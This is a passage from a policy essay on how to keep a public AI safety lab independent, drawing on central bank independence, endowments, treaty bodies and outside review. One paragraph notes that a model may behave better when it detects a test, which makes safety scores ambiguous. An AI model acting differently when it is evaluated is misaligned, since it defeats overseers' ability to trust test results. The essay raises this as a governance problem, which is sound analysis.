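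A government that paid for a frontier lab would have a similar problem. It might sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model until testing was complete, then break the promise when a rival country released such a model.

The evidence that independent central banks keep inflation low looked very strong at first. In a 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year, while Spain and New Zealand, with some of the least independent, averaged around 8%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so the lower inflation seemed to have no downside.

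Adam Posen soon argued that central bank independence had not caused the low inflation. In his view, countries with a powerful financial industry, which dislikes inflation, get both an independent central bank and stable prices. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that legal independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade, public debt and past inflation. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that in poorer countries, legal independence did not predict inflation, but frequent replacement of the central bank's governor did.

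Later evidence is more favorable to independence. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave central banks more independence. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in under two years, and the bank then cut interest rates while prices were rising quickly. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022, though expensive energy also contributed. Independence probably helps, but less than the early comparisons suggested, and a law protecting it does little if the president ignores it.

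Unlike a safety lab, a central bank can also be judged by a number that everyone can check. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. Shoppers can roughly judge the result from grocery prices, and if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter.

No comparable number exists for AI safety. Researchers could score models on a fixed set of dangerous tasks, but such tests wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain this with a simple model. A system's score equals its true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random noise divided by the test's validity, *B*:

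score = quality + bias + noise / *B*

The variance caused by noise is therefore proportional to 1/*B*², so halving a test's validity quadruples that part of the variance. Validity falls as models improve, because a question distinguishes between models only when its difficulty is close to what the best ones can do. It also falls when the questions leak into training data. Language models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within 18 months of its release.

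AI safety is harder to measure than the price of bread, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. A good safety score could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it detected the test. Counting disasters doesn't help much, because a lab could go ten years without one through excellent work or luck.

For these reasons, a government should hesitate to give a lab as much freedom as a central bank has. If the lab were wasting its independence, voters might not find out for years.

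### Money, ownership and treaties

Funding a lab for several years at a time would make it harder for legislators to punish it through the budget, but they could still cancel the money, as the US Congress did with funds it had approved in advance for public broadcasters. An endowment is safer, because the government hands over the capital once and the lab is funded from the returns. West Germany did this for science in 1961, when it used money from the privatisation of Volkswagen to set up a research foundation that still awards grants. However, the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony still choose the foundation's trustees.

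A frontier lab would need an impossibly large endowment. The proposed European laboratory would cost nearly €12 billion a year. If it could safely spend 4% of its endowment annually, it would need about €290 billion, even if its costs stopped rising. Endowing only the researchers would take far less. A team of 500 safety researchers who cost €400,000 each would need €200 million a year, or €5 billion of capital. A government could endow this team and vote on the computing budget separately. Politicians could then cut funding for the newest chips, but not for the staff who would notice and explain what the country was losing.

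The independence of a separate legal body depends on who appoints its board. In 1995 the US Supreme Court decided that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government for free speech purposes, even though the law that created it said otherwise. The court reasoned that the government had set Amtrak up for public purposes and permanently controlled most of its board. An American lab that wanted a university's constitutional rights would therefore need someone other than the president to choose most of its board. Universities and scientific academies could nominate members instead, but this would revive the complaint that the lab answered to nobody voters can remove.

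A treaty body such as CERN offers the best protection against capture by one faction, because no single government controls it. It also suits the principle that everyone affected should have a say. But it works poorly if one member provides too much of the funding. The United States was the World Health Organization's largest funder when Trump ordered the country's withdrawal on his first day back in office. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The organisation cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth.

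Treaty members can also exert political control together. CERN's member states ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Many people would call the decision accountable, since the member states debated it for more than two years and announced it publicly, but it still excluded scientists for their government's actions.

### Publication and outside review

A duty to publish places little burden on the lab and makes the other protections easier to enforce. The founding law could require the lab to release every safety evaluation within, say, 90 days, unless an independent panel agreed to a delay. A minister who wanted to hold back an evaluation would have to request a delay, and the request would be on record. Officials could still classify a finding, so the law should at least require the lab to publish the number of reports it was withholding.

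The duty to publish should exclude test questions. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret, because publishing them makes them useless, and publishing the procedures for writing and scoring the test, because that makes it more trustworthy. They also recommend independent governance. Someone outside the lab would still need to see the secret questions, or officials could quietly remove the ones that embarrassed them.

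That makes outside review necessary, but its value depends on who picks the reviewers. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's committee of outside vaccine advisers and chose their replacements himself, several of whom had criticised vaccines. He said the old committee had conflicts of interest and that replacing all of its members would restore public trust. He was able to do this even though the members were well qualified and had fixed terms.

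Ball's case for competing private bodies is more persuasive when applied to inspecting a public lab than to replacing one. If a legislature's auditor, a foreign institute and a privately funded group could each inspect the lab's models, a minister who wanted to suppress a finding would have to silence all three. Ball argues that charities are willing to pay for such work. The reviewers would need a legal right of access, because the lab could otherwise end an inspection by revoking an inspector's login, without dismissing anyone. They should also have no role in promoting the lab. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it to remove that conflict.
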